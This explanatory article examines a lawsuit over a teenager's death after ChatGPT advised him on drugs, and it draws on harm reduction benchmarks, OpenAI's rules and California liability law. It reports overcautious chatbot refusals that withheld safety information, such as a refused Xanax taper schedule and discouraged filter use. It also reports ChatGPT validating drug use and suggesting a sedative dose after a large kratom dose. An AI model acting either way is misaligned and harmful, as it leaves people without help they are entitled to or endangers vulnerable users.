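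Experts could also repeatedly give Sam's questions to the version of GPT-4o he used, with and without his saved notes, and with and without the earlier conversation. If the dangerous answers mostly disappeared without the notes, memory would be the likely cause. Running the same questions through the model that refused him in April 2024 would test the claim that GPT-4o made the difference. These tests require OpenAI to keep the old models. The family's lawsuit demands that OpenAI destroy GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK, but the family would benefit from waiting until their own experts have finished testing it.

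### What OpenAI could have done differently by May 2025

Several safer designs were possible with existing technology. OpenAI could have kept the older model's refusals for questions about mixing drugs, though refusing has drawbacks for people who will take them anyway. It could have sent urgent health questions to o3, though the answers would have been slower and more expensive. It already had classifiers that blocked some responses about self-harm, and could have trained one to catch replies that suggest a sedative to someone who has just reported taking a large dose of another depressant. It could also have made ChatGPT more cautious when a stored note about the user mentioned a substance use disorder.

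Rob Eleveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told SFGATE there was "zero chance" that general models trained on the whole internet could ever be safe for health advice, and said health products should use only vetted information. That is hard to accept as a flat rule, because the later scores show that general models have improved a great deal without such a restriction.

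OpenAI later took a less drastic approach with GPT-5, using "safe completions", a training method that teaches a model to give a partial or general answer when the details could be dangerous. A model trained this way could have answered Sam's last question by explaining why the combination can stop a person's breathing, without giving the dose. OpenAI released GPT-5 about ten weeks after he died. The company's records would show how far along the method was in May, and whether anyone had proposed using it in GPT-4o.

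## Whether a chatbot should answer questions about drug use

OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o to refuse Sam's drug questions or to answer them more safely, and people who work on drug safety disagree about which is better. Some want chatbots to refuse and refer the user to a professional. Others want them, like drug services, to give practical safety information to people who will take drugs anyway. Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition would leave health questions to licensed systems that use only vetted sources.

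### Refusing and referring

A chatbot cannot see whether a user is drowsy or breathing slowly, or check what he has swallowed. Even an accurate answer about a dose can be fatal if the user leaves out a fact, as Sam apparently left out the alcohol. Refusals are also easier to test because anyone can count them, whereas it takes an expert to judge hundreds of different answers about drug mixtures.

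A refusal can leave a user without safety information, as happened in November 2023. In the published exchange, ChatGPT referred Sam to a professional, though an 18-year-old was unlikely to call a doctor on a Sunday to ask how to get high. It didn't even warn him against mixing kratom with alcohol or sedatives.

A doctor might not have helped much either. In *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death*, Lindell recalls telling her psychiatrist about kratom, which she had been taking for months. He told her it was far too dangerous and shut down the discussion. She argues that such reactions send patients to less reliable sources. Rhana Hashemi, a Stanford researcher who founded the drug education group Know Drugs, similarly told DoubleBlind that when institutions don't offer teenagers credible information, "young people still go looking."

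This is plausible, but no published study appears to compare what people do after a refusal with what they do after getting safety information. Other sources are also not always worse. Lindell thinks Reddit users would have quickly downvoted the idea of taking Xanax for nausea.

Withholding information can also be dangerous. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios, nine of them about harm reduction, and collected 3,600 responses. It scored the models for giving dangerous advice and for leaving out what the user needed. In one scenario, a patient who takes 6 milligrams of Xanax a day has ten days of pills left and cannot find a doctor to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded replies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a tapering schedule, although it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to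 get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it provided a schedule every time.

In the pairs of scenarios that Gringras examined most closely, five models scored 69 percent when answering patients and 82 percent when answering doctors on recommended actions that safety training tends to discourage. On other actions, the scores were nearly equal. He chose scenarios in which safety training would conflict with the recommended action, so the figures don't show how often that happens in ordinary use. The results also depend heavily on the scoring, since a second AI grader, using a simpler scale, found no harmful omission in 87 percent of the replies that the main grader had marked down for one.

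The Xanax patient needed help to stop taking a drug safely, whereas Sam was thinking of adding one. His last question is closer to the benchmark's six control scenarios, in which the right answer is to be cautious. A refusal on May 31 would have spared him the suggested dose and the remark about smoothing out the high. But a bare refusal would have left out the warning about alcohol, and ChatGPT had already told him two weeks earlier that Xanax helped with this kind of nausea. A useful refusal would have explained the danger, as the safe completions that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 can do.

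### What a harm reduction worker does

Harm reduction workers help people without requiring them to quit drugs first, but they don't have to approve of the drug use or play down its dangers. The National Harm Reduction Coalition, in principles reprinted in Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management*, rejects any attempt to "minimize or ignore the real and tragic harm and danger" of illicit drugs. ChatGPT fell short of that standard when it praised Sam's plan to take more cough syrup and when it told him that blurred vision was normal.

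A trained worker who heard Sam's last question would first ask what else he had taken, how much and when. The source of the Xanax would matter too, because counterfeit tablets sometimes contain fentanyl, a very strong opioid.

The worker would then tell Sam that Xanax would not make the kratom safer, and that together they could stop his breathing while he slept. The worker would add that alcohol made this more likely. ChatGPT gave Sam some of this information, but after the warning it suggested a dose.

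Next, the worker would advise him not to be alone. Someone who is losing consciousness cannot monitor his own breathing or call for help. People with nobody nearby can call Never Use Alone, an American hotline whose operators stay on the phone while a caller takes drugs and send an ambulance if the caller stops responding. Sam was at his family's home. Many 19-year-olds would refuse to wake a parent, but his mother already knew about his drinking.

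Finally, the worker would say to call 911 if he was hard to wake, was breathing slowly or irregularly, was gurgling or snoring heavily, or had blue or gray lips. Naloxone, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, does not reverse the effects of Xanax or alcohol, so a household that had it would still need an ambulance. Because fear of the police stops some people from calling, the worker might add that California law protects people from some drug possession charges when they seek medical help for an overdose.

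None of ChatGPT's published replies from that night advised Sam to have someone check on him or listed emergency signs, though a chatbot could do both. Human workers also offer a relationship, which is harder to imitate. Joshua White, who founded the psychedelic support line Fireside Project, told DoubleBlind that chatbots "endlessly validate", while a person can sense when validation is dangerous. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, founder of Rebel Harm Reduction, said 18 months was plenty of time for a worker to form a bond that could have saved Sam's life.

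White and Kellye run services of the kind they recommend, and their staff cannot be with everyone late at night. ChatGPT was available when Sam wanted to ask. But American poison control centers also take free calls at any hour, and ChatGPT could have given him the number.

Harm reduction workers disagree about whether to give dosing information. "It's a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give people dosing advice," Kellye said. Some harm reduction websites publish dose ranges, on the theory that people who are going to take a drug are safer if they know how much is too much. Someone who holds that view could defend a careful answer to Sam's 2023 question about kratom, but would find it much harder to defend suggesting a dose of Xanax to someone who had just taken a large amount of kratom.

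### How well chatbots answer drug questions

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of chatbots on harm reduction questions. It tested 11 models on 2,160 questions, taken with their answers from four harm reduction sources. Of the questions, 1,638 were yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether someone can drive after taking a certain drug. Another 372 asked for quantities, including doses and the time a drug takes to work, and 150 asked how risky it was to mix two drugs.

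The models seldom refused. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, answered every yes-or-no question, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model Sam used, gave valid answers to 99.8 percent of all the questions. However, the researchers had told the models that the yes-or-no questions were about harm reduction and instructed them to begin their answers with "Yes" or "No". Ordinary users, who give no such instructions, may have seen more refusals.

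GPT-4.1 answered 88.0 percent of those questions correctly, and GPT-4o mini 88.4 percent. These figures don't distinguish errors of needless caution from errors of false reassurance, which are far more dangerous. Wang and colleagues also found that models had serious difficulty with quantities and drug combinations, which many of Sam's questions were about.

In July 2025, less than two months after Sam died, Choo, Smith and colleagues tested four chatbots, including GPT-4o itself, for *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (2026). They gave the chatbots 12 prompts about filters that remove particles from crushed tablets before injection. Research has linked these filters to fewer infections. The team scored the replies out of 60 against advice from established drug services.

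| Chatbot | Score | Instructions for using a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | Complete |
| ChatGPT-4o | 77% | Given, with some steps missing |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled version) | 22% | Refused |
| Llama 4 | 18% | Refused |

GPT-4o answered every prompt, but it recommended a syringe too small for many tablets. DeepSeek's model refused to explain how to use a filter and, in reply to another prompt, wrote that using any filter was "highly discouraged due to significant health risks". That may be a worse mistake, because a user who believed it might inject without a filter. A model that avoids helping people take drugs can therefore still give them dangerous misinformation.

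Earlier research is consistent with this but gives no comparable error rate. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reports that Giorgi and colleagues asked language models real people's drug questions and found some answers incomplete, misleading or potentially unsafe. A researcher interviewed for Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans* warned that chatbots can make critical errors while sounding compassionate and clinically informed, a tone that leads users to trust them more.

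Like HealthBench, these tests are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves after months of conversation with one person. Choo and colleagues used new accounts with no history and asked no follow-up questions. GPT-4o's fairly good score therefore reflects roughly how it would have answered a new user. A test closer to Sam's case would follow simulated users for weeks and count how often the chatbot warned them about a drug and later suggested a dose.

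### Vetted sources and licensed systems

Eleveld told SFGATE that AI health products should need a license and should not answer questions they lack good information about. A licensing body could require testing before release and withdraw a system that failed. The parties to the lawsuit separately dispute whether the law already requires a license for what ChatGPT did.

Part of this idea is already in use. In May 2025, the month Sam died, Australia's Alcohol and Drug Foundation launched a chatbot called dib that draws only on the foundation's website. According to TalkingDrugs' *Is there a place for AI in harm reduction*, drug clinicians and people with experience of drug use tested it extensively to improve its accuracy and tone.

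To measure how much vetted sources help, Wang and colleagues repeated their test with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant passages before it answers. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 88 to 93 percent, and that of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 88 to 95 percent. But the passages came from the same sources as the correct answers, so the program was searching documents that contained the answers. Even then, GPT-4.1 got 7 percent of the questions wrong.

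Some models did worse when given the vetted passages. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B answered 96 percent of questions as instructed without them and 59 percent with them. OpenBio-70B, a model built for medicine, went from giving valid answers to 83 percent of the questions about mixing drugs to giving none.

Chatbots built for a narrow purpose can also give unsafe answers. *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026) describes a chatbot that coaches people recovering from substance use. Testers sent it messages meant to provoke unsafe replies. The part of Glow that helps users trace what led them to use drugs mishandled 10 of 18 messages, while the part that helps them find solutions mishandled 2 of 21. When one tester wrote that smoking all day kept him functioning, Glow replied, "That makes total sense," which is similar to the validation ChatGPT gave Sam.

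Some drugs have very few good sources. White pointed out that restrictions held back research on many substances for years, and Sam complained in 2023 that he could find little information about kratom. A system that followed Eleveld's rule strictly might have had to decline his question about how much to take, leaving him without an answer, as ChatGPT's refusal did. Such a system could have handled his last question more easily, because the danger of combining depressants is well known.

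Such a system could have helped Sam only if he had used it. He took his drug questions to the same program he used for homework, and he might never have opened a separate drug information service. General chatbots would need to refer people to such a service or consult the vetted sources themselves. OpenAI has begun offering outside developers models that can consult sources. In November 2026, it introduced healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

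Supporters of all three approaches could agree that the main advice to Sam on May 31 should have been not to take the Xanax. They would disagree much more about what to tell him in November 2023, when he wanted to know how much kratom was too much and had not said he had taken anything.

### OpenAI's rules on drug questions

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, combines refusal with harm reduction. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to refuse when a user shows intent to do something illegal, because helping "would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". The models could still offer neutral facts about the consequences and suggest alternatives, without shaming the user.

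Another rule covered dangerous situations, legal or not, and required models to avoid advice that "if improper could result in immediate physical harm". On medical questions, they were to provide information but leave "definitive advice" to licensed professionals. But OpenAI did not want models to refer users to professionals instead of helping them. In one of its examples, a user asks whether he is chopping vegetables correctly, and a reply that only recommends professional guidance counts as a violation.

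ChatGPT's last known answer to Sam seems to break the rules on physical harm and medical advice. It gave him a specific dose of a sedative, and wrong advice could kill him that night. Whether it broke the rule on illegal behavior is less clear, because kratom was legal in California and Sam may have had a prescription for the Xanax. OpenAI also told its models never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse, but ChatGPT could still have asked whether he had been drinking.

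The rules on illegal behavior and physical harm appear almost unchanged in the version that OpenAI published in October 2025, so they were almost certainly in force in May. The family's lawyers quote the rules to show that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to discuss drugs without preaching. The 2025 versions support that claim about tone but don't include an instruction to recommend doses. The lawyers may therefore do better to argue that OpenAI sold a model that did not follow the company's rules.

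OpenAI has revised the rules several times since Sam died. In September 2025, it replaced plain refusals with "safe completion", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October version also told models to respond protectively when context suggests "a credible risk to the user's safety or life", even if the user has not mentioned suicide or self-harm. That could apply to someone who reports taking a large dose of kratom, although OpenAI's examples in that passage are of people in despair.

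In December 2025, OpenAI added stricter rules for users aged 13 to 17. Under these rules, ChatGPT should refuse to take part in substance misuse and, when it sees a credible risk, encourage the user to involve a parent or another trusted adult. OpenAI's summary of its latest update, from August 2026, lists no change on drugs, so the late 2025 rules apparently still apply to adults. Sam was 19, too old for the teenage rules, but involving a parent would have been good advice for him on May 31.

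## Whether ChatGPT's advice caused the death

OpenAI is liable for bad advice only if the advice contributed to Sam's death. The family alleges, according to CBS News, that he would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming. To prove that, they need evidence of what he took that night, why he took it, and what he would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently.

### What the toxicology report leaves open

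The toxicology report attributed the death to the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, but the only published measurement from it is the blood alcohol level, which SFGATE reported as 0.125 percent. That level makes a person drunk but would rarely kill an adult by itself.

The level of alprazolam, the drug in Xanax, would be more useful. The US prescribing information for Xanax gives peak blood levels of about 8 nanograms per milliliter after 0.5 milligrams, the most ChatGPT suggested, and about 37 after 3 milligrams. A result near the lower figure would fit the family's claim that Sam followed the advice. A much higher one would suggest that he took far more, or that he still had some in his body from earlier use. Neither result would be conclusive, because the body takes about 11 hours to clear half the drug, and levels can change after death.

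It is also unclear when he drank. Harrison Dupré, summarizing the complaint, puts Nelson's drinking before his question about nausea. If he drank only afterward, he met ChatGPT's condition about alcohol when he read the answer, and the published part of that answer contains no warning against drinking later.

Nobody has said publicly whether the laboratory tested for 7-OH, which Sam asked about at the start of the conversation. According to the review *From kratom to 7-hydroxymitragynine*, laboratories long lacked targeted tests for 7-OH and often measured mitragynine, the main active chemical in kratom leaves, as a stand-in for kratom in general. Even a positive test for 7-OH might not show that Sam took it, because the body makes some from mitragynine. In 51 autopsies described in the review, 7-OH levels were usually lower than mitragynine levels, but in some cases they were disproportionately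 high, which suggested that the person had taken a concentrated product.

If Sam took concentrated 7-OH, OpenAI could argue that the 7-OH would have killed him even without the Xanax. The family could reply that he had just asked ChatGPT about 7-OH, so the chatbot had good reason to find out which product he had taken.

### What research on kratom deaths shows

Most people who die with kratom in their bodies have also taken something else. In *Notes from the Field*, Olsen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019) examined 27,338 overdose deaths in 27 states for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Of those deaths, 91 involved kratom, and in all but seven of the 91 the person had also taken another substance, according to *Kratom safety and toxicology in the public health context*. The researchers cautioned that even those seven people might have taken something the tests missed.

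The 2026 review *Is kratom contributing to deaths in polypharmacy cases?* compares five sets of data on kratom deaths. The share involving other drugs ranged from 79 percent of 233 deaths in the largest set to all four deaths in the smallest. The reviewers consider this range highly uncertain, partly because older toxicology tests covered fewer drugs.

*Articles You Might Have Missed*, a digest of toxicology research, summarizes a study of 12,623 death investigations. Investigators detected mitragynine in 65 of them. Most of the people who died in these cases had taken several substances, and 54 percent had taken fentanyl. In 79 percent of cases, the death certificate listed mitragynine as a contributing cause rather than the only one. Investigators detected 7-OH in only four cases.

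These figures make it plausible that the combination killed Sam. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous his particular mixture was, because fentanyl can kill on its own. Death counts also leave out people who mix kratom with a sedative and survive, as he apparently did on May 17.

A closer match is a case Norwegian doctors reported in 2014, in which a middle-aged man died after taking kratom and zopiclone, a sleeping pill that acts on the same brain system as Xanax. His blood contained zopiclone and two other prescription drugs at normal therapeutic levels. The doctors concluded that mitragynine and 7-OH had probably contributed to his death, and noted that his lungs looked like those of someone who had overdosed on opioids. OpenAI could cite this case too, because the doctors emphasized the role of kratom.

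Sam's mitragynine level might help to show how much the kratom contributed. The forensic study *Quantification of kratom alkaloids mitragynine, 7-hydroxy mitragynine, mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, and dihydro-7-hydroxy mitragynine* describes levels of 100 to 500 nanograms per milliliter as a possible contributor worth examining, and levels above 1,000 as more likely to be the cause. The Norwegian man's level was 1,060. These figures are rough guides, since levels in blood from the thigh ranged from 3.5 to 3,600 in the 35 deaths reviewed in *The acute adverse health effects of kratom*, 15 of which were attributed to mixed drug toxicity. The amount swallowed is no better a guide. Suriaga, Tappen and colleagues (2026), in *Association of postmortem mitragynine positivity with fatal drug toxicity in polysubstance exposures*, write that researchers have established no link between the amount of kratom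 a person takes and the cause of its toxic effects.

Craig Smolin, the University of California, San Francisco toxicologist, rejected any dose of Xanax for someone using kratom, but SFGATE did not quote him on whether half a milligram could have made the difference between life and death. The family will need an expert who can answer that question, because California courts require expert evidence that a drug probably caused the harm, not just that it could have.

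### The substantial factor test

A California jury would ask whether OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Sam's death, meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause or even the main one. But conduct ordinarily fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it.

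The California Supreme Court endorsed this test for negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A 12-year-old boy who could not swim had drowned in a lake on an outing with a friend's family. The jury found that the friend's parents had been careless but that this was not the "proximate cause" of his death. The court threw out the verdict because that phrase could have led jurors to focus on the last event before he drowned. Sam's lawyers can use the same reasoning if OpenAI focuses on his final decision to take a pill.

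The test works well for a death from several drugs. If Sam would have survived the alcohol and kratom without the Xanax, then the Xanax was a cause of his death, even if he would also have survived without the alcohol. If the alcohol and kratom would have killed him anyway, persuading him to add Xanax would not ordinarily count as a cause.

Jurors also need to decide what Sam would have done if ChatGPT had given a proper answer. In November 2023, he responded to a refusal by writing that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, which suggests he might also have taken the Xanax if ChatGPT had simply refused to answer. Firmly telling him not to take it, and explaining why, might have worked better, because he kept asking how to stay safe. But earlier in the same conversation, he had read ChatGPT's warning about mixing sedatives, and he still asked about Xanax.

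### Did the last answer lead him to take Xanax?

Engadget quotes the family's allegation that Sam died following the "exact medical advice GPT-4o had provided and approved". To prove this, the family must first show that he took the Xanax after reading the answer. The evidence for that is circumstantial but fairly good. He asked whether small amounts would help, which suggests he had not taken any yet, and the laboratory later found Xanax in his body. There is no report that anyone saw him take it or that he told ChatGPT he had. Records from his phone and computer might show how long he stayed awake, and a count of any remaining pills might show how many he took.

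The family must also show that ChatGPT's answer influenced Nelson. He already had Xanax, or knew where to get it, and he raised the idea himself that night. But people usually ask whether something will work because they have not yet decided to do it. ChatGPT told him that Xanax could help and suggested a dose, and a jury could reasonably conclude that this made him more likely to take it.

The word "exact" is a problem for the family. If Sam had already been drinking, as the complaint apparently concedes, ChatGPT's condition about alcohol meant that he should take no Xanax. OpenAI's best argument on causation is that Sam acted on the part of the answer that recommended Xanax and disregarded the part that ruled it out for him.

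The family's best reply is that OpenAI should have expected this mistake. A nauseous student who has been drinking and has taken a large dose of kratom may not read a conditional sentence carefully at 12:30 a.m. If jurors think it was foreseeable that someone in that state would ignore the condition, his mistake does not break the causal link between ChatGPT's answer and his death.

The family can add that ChatGPT had information suggesting that Sam had been drinking. He had been asking about combining alcohol with pills since January 2024, and ChatGPT had stored a note that he abused several substances. But OpenAI can also use those earlier conversations, because his December 2024 question about lethal amounts shows that he knew Xanax and alcohol could kill.

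The amount of Xanax he took is not public. If it was several times what ChatGPT suggested, OpenAI can argue that he ignored its advice on quantity as well as on alcohol. The family could still argue that ChatGPT's answer persuaded him to take Xanax at all, but jurors would probably give that argument less weight.

The half-milligram dose is harder to interpret because Sam's tolerance may have fallen by May 31. On May 17, the day his friend reported an overdose that Sam survived, ChatGPT advised him on lowering his tolerance, which can fall within weeks. If he followed that advice, even a dose that seems trivial next to that overdose would have been riskier for him on May 31 than before. No published evidence shows whether he followed it.

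The family also alleges that ChatGPT never urged him to get medical help that night. This failure contributed to his death only if he would probably have listened and help would have come in time. On May 17, ChatGPT told him to get help urgently, and no published account says he went to a hospital. But he had visited a clinic with his mother the day before he died, so he was willing to accept help in some circumstances. She was presumably at home that night and could have called an ambulance if he had woken her.

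### Did months of encouragement put him in danger?

The family argues more broadly that ChatGPT increased Sam's drug use over many months and made him feel safer than he was. The ABA Journal quotes their allegation that it became "a validator of harmful behaviors" and "gamified the pursuit of getting high". They also allege that it told him how to obtain illicit drugs and which to take next, according to Insurance Journal. Turner-Scott made a more limited claim to SFGATE before she sued. She accepted that taking drugs was her son's choice, but believed ChatGPT was a major contributor to his death because it encouraged him and gave him a false sense of security.

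Under this argument, the family doesn't have to prove that Sam followed the last answer exactly. It may also explain why he ignored the warning about alcohol. ChatGPT had often warned him about a drug and then helped him take it, and he had survived each time, so he could easily have come to treat its warnings as a formality.

It is much harder to show that ChatGPT made him use more drugs, since his interest in them came before its advice. The graphs described by PPC Land show his messages rising steeply, but they cover every subject. Even if his drug questions rose just as steeply, ChatGPT's answers might have led him to take more drugs, or he might have asked more because he was already taking more. Some of its warnings may also have kept him from taking something worse.

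Better evidence would come from comparing the dates of his chats with friends' accounts, medical records and records of what he bought. The family would want to find occasions when he took a drug because ChatGPT had suggested it. The published excerpts contain possible examples, but they have little connection to how he died. On May 2, for instance, ChatGPT suggested phenibut for kratom withdrawal, but there is no report that he took it. ChatGPT also praised his plan to take a larger dose of cough syrup, but the reported cause of death does not include cough syrup.

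The May 17 conversation is more relevant because ChatGPT reassured Sam about taking kratom and Xanax together and mentioned a nausea remedy. Two weeks later, he asked about that remedy. The family would do better to build its case around this conversation than around 18 months of general encouragement. If jurors think the conversation gave Sam confidence in the combination, they will also have more reason to think ChatGPT's last answer influenced him.

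### How Sam's own fault would affect an award

Even if the family proves causation, Sam's own carelessness could reduce the money they receive. Section 1714 of the Civil Code, as summarized in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an AI bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, "except so far as" the injured person brought the injury on himself. California courts once read this to mean that any carelessness by the injured person defeated a negligence claim. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the state Supreme Court replaced that rule with comparative fault, which reduces an award in proportion to the injured person's share of the blame.

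If a jury put the family's losses at $1 million and assigned 40 percent of the fault to Sam, the award would fall to $600,000. At 90 percent, the family would still receive $100,000.

OpenAI can therefore use Sam's drinking in two ways. If OpenAI persuades the jury that the alcohol made ChatGPT's answer irrelevant to his death, it pays nothing. If the jury decides only that he was careless to take Xanax after drinking, OpenAI pays less.

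A jury could reasonably assign Nelson a large share of the blame. He was an adult, he knew that these drugs could be fatal together, and he had read several warnings. California law requires people who have been drinking or taking drugs to be as careful as sober people. His condition that night therefore does not excuse his carelessness, though it may increase OpenAI's share of the blame, because the company should have foreseen it.

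Comparative fault applies to nearly all of the family's claims:

- **Negligence.** It applies to the claims about design, warnings and unlicensed medical practice, and to the negligent undertaking claim against Altman.
- **Strict liability.** It applies here too. *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) concerned a driver who was thrown from his car after a crash. His family blamed a defective door latch, while the manufacturer pointed out that he had been drinking and was not wearing a seat belt. The California Supreme Court held that a user's carelessness can reduce an award even when the product was defective.
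- **Wrongful death and the survival action.** Sam's fault reduces what his mother can recover for her own losses, as well as what his estate can recover for his. These claims depend on the ones above, so the jury would not deduct his share twice.
- **Unfair Competition Law.** This claim offers no damages to reduce.

The jury could also assign fault to other people, such as whoever supplied the Xanax or sold the kratom. Under Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, each defendant pays for losses such as lost companionship only in proportion to its own share of the fault. Suppose $800,000 of the $1 million is for lost companionship and the rest is for financial losses, and that the jury assigns 40 percent of the fault to Sam, 10 percent to a kratom seller and 50 percent to OpenAI. OpenAI would owe half of the $800,000, or $400,000. It could also have to pay all of the financial losses left after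 subtracting Sam's share, or $120,000, for a total of $520,000.

### Whether OpenAI can blame the AI

OpenAI cannot defend itself by blaming ChatGPT if AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to this case. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban on this defense "narrow but targeted".

California's Civil Code, as published by FindLaw, expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. According to a California Legislature analysis, senators amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify its effect on defenses and evidence. OpenAI can therefore still point to Sam's earlier drug use, his drinking and the amount of Xanax he took.

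AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't create a new kind of liability. The family must still prove that ChatGPT was defective or that OpenAI was careless. Their lawyers describe the law more broadly. In a passage quoted by Insurance Journal, they wrote that if plaintiffs prove an AI product harmed them, its makers "will be liable for that harm", however autonomous it is.

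It may be hard to tell which arguments the ban covers. OpenAI could not avoid responsibility by arguing that GPT-4o recommended Xanax on its own, but it could apparently argue that nobody could have foreseen such an answer. Testimony that engineers cannot fully predict a model's output could support either argument, so a judge might have to limit how OpenAI's lawyers use it. The lawyers presumably also could not ask the jury to assign ChatGPT a percentage of the fault, because that would amount to the banned defense.

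AB 316 may not apply to this case. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, seven months after Sam died and four months before his family sued. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to apply Proposition 51 to a student's injury case because he was injured before voters passed it. OpenAI could argue that applying AB 316 here would similarly change the legal consequences of events that happened before it took effect. The family could reply that the law only controls what defendants may argue at trial, and that this trial has not yet begun.

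The answer may make little practical difference. OpenAI has not publicly blamed ChatGPT's autonomy for Sam's death, and a manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability for a defective product by saying the product acted on its own.

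## Whether ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license

The family also relies on a second California law, in effect since January 1, 2026, that forbids AI systems from posing as licensed health professionals. Their most unusual claim rests on this law and the state's much older ban on practicing medicine without a license. They argue that it was illegal for OpenAI to let ChatGPT give Sam personal medical advice, whether or not the advice was good.

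The lawyers wrote in the complaint that ChatGPT "engaged in the unlicensed practice of medicine" by recommending doses, according to Bloomberg Law. Bergman said in Tech Justice Law's press release that ChatGPT had advised Sam like a professional despite having "no license, no training, and no moral compass". Turner-Scott said ChatGPT would be in jail today if it had been a person.

### California's ban on unlicensed practice

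News reports on the complaint do not give the older law's section number, but it is almost certainly section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code. The same lawyers cite that section in *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, Tech Justice Law's suit for the former pastor who had a blood clot in his lungs. Tech Justice Law's complaint for Michael Lines includes a similar claim, labeled "negligence (Cal. Business Code)".

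Section 2052, as summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), makes it a crime to do either of two things without a valid license. The first is to practice, or advertise oneself as practicing, any system of treating the sick. The second is to diagnose, treat, operate on or prescribe for anyone's physical or mental condition. Either is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and possible jail time. A person can commit the second offense without claiming to be a doctor.

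Section 2038 of the same code defines diagnosis broadly, to include any attempt to establish whether someone has a disorder, "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever", even if the service is free. It also expressly includes using a machine to make a diagnosis and telling the person the result. This wording helps the family, although lawmakers were not thinking of chatbots when they wrote it.

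Without exceptions, language this broad would make it a crime for a parent to give a child aspirin for a headache. Section 2058 therefore exempts emergency help and "the domestic administration of family remedies". Sections 2053.5 and 2053.6 also exempt herbalists and other alternative practitioners who tell clients in writing that they are unlicensed. They lose that exemption if they prescribe controlled drugs, advise a client to stop taking prescribed ones, or willfully diagnose and treat someone in a way that creates a risk of death.

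The Winters complaint argues that OpenAI cannot use the exemption for alternative practitioners, partly because it did not disclose that GPT-4o was unlicensed. In Sam's case, the exemption would also not apply if suggesting a dose of Xanax counts as prescribing it, because Xanax is a controlled drug.

### Information or treatment

OpenAI's most natural defense is that ChatGPT provides information. Publishers of medical websites and reference books publish doses without a license, and this isn't generally considered practicing medicine. CBS News described the Winters case as a dispute over whether ChatGPT had gone from providing information to practicing medicine.

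The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction for investment advice in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions but kept publishing newsletters about stocks. The court let him continue because the newsletters did not give individual advice to any client. In a separate opinion, Justice Byron White wrote that a professional is someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment about that client's needs.

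By that standard, ChatGPT's last known answer to Sam looks more like practicing medicine than publishing information. A reference book could have answered his general question about Xanax and nausea. But he had just told ChatGPT how much kratom he had taken, and it replied with his "Best Move Right Now", including a dose and the symptoms that would justify taking it. According to PPC Land, the complaint also cites ChatGPT's assessments of his tolerance and its predictions of how drugs would affect someone of his weight.

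Some of the most damaging chats fit this claim poorly because ChatGPT was not treating an illness, as when it helped Sam plan a cough syrup high. A drug dealer who tells a customer how much to take is breaking other laws, but few people would call that practicing medicine. The family's best examples are the nausea answer, the plan for easing kratom withdrawal and the reassurance about blurred vision, because in each ChatGPT was responding to a symptom or a medical problem.

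OpenAI can also argue that software is not a "person" and that no employee ever considered Sam's symptoms. The family can answer that they are suing the company, and that "person" in California statutes normally includes companies. A federal appeals court accepted a comparable argument about legal advice in *In re Reynoso* (2007). The seller's online program filled in customers' bankruptcy forms, chose which property they could protect from creditors and supplied the legal citations. The court held that the seller had practiced law without a license under California law because the program, though automated, gave customers personal advice.

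The bankruptcy case differs from the Nelson lawsuit because the seller had advertised its program's legal expertise, whereas OpenAI says that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The court also limited its decision to the facts before it. Still, the decision shows that a company is not exempt from licensing laws just because its professional advice is automated.

A disclaimer would help OpenAI most against an accusation that it advertised ChatGPT as a doctor. It would help less against the part of section 2052 that covers diagnosing and treating, since an unlicensed surgeon would still be breaking the law if he told patients he had no license. Lawmakers could give disclaimers more legal weight, as Texas did for legal software. In 1999, a federal judge there ruled that a program for writing wills and contracts amounted to unlicensed legal practice. Within months, the legislature exempted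 software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court threw out the ruling. California has no similar exemption for medical software.

The lawyers also argue that ChatGPT's disclaimers became rarer over time. In the Winters complaint, they describe an October 2024 answer about a numb thigh that told the user when to see a doctor. They allege that by early 2025, ChatGPT was giving him a treatment plan of diet changes and supplements without such advice. Sam's published chats show a different pattern, because ChatGPT was still warning him on his last night. The quoted parts of its answer that night warned him about the drugs but did not tell him that he needed a doctor's judgment before taking Xanax.

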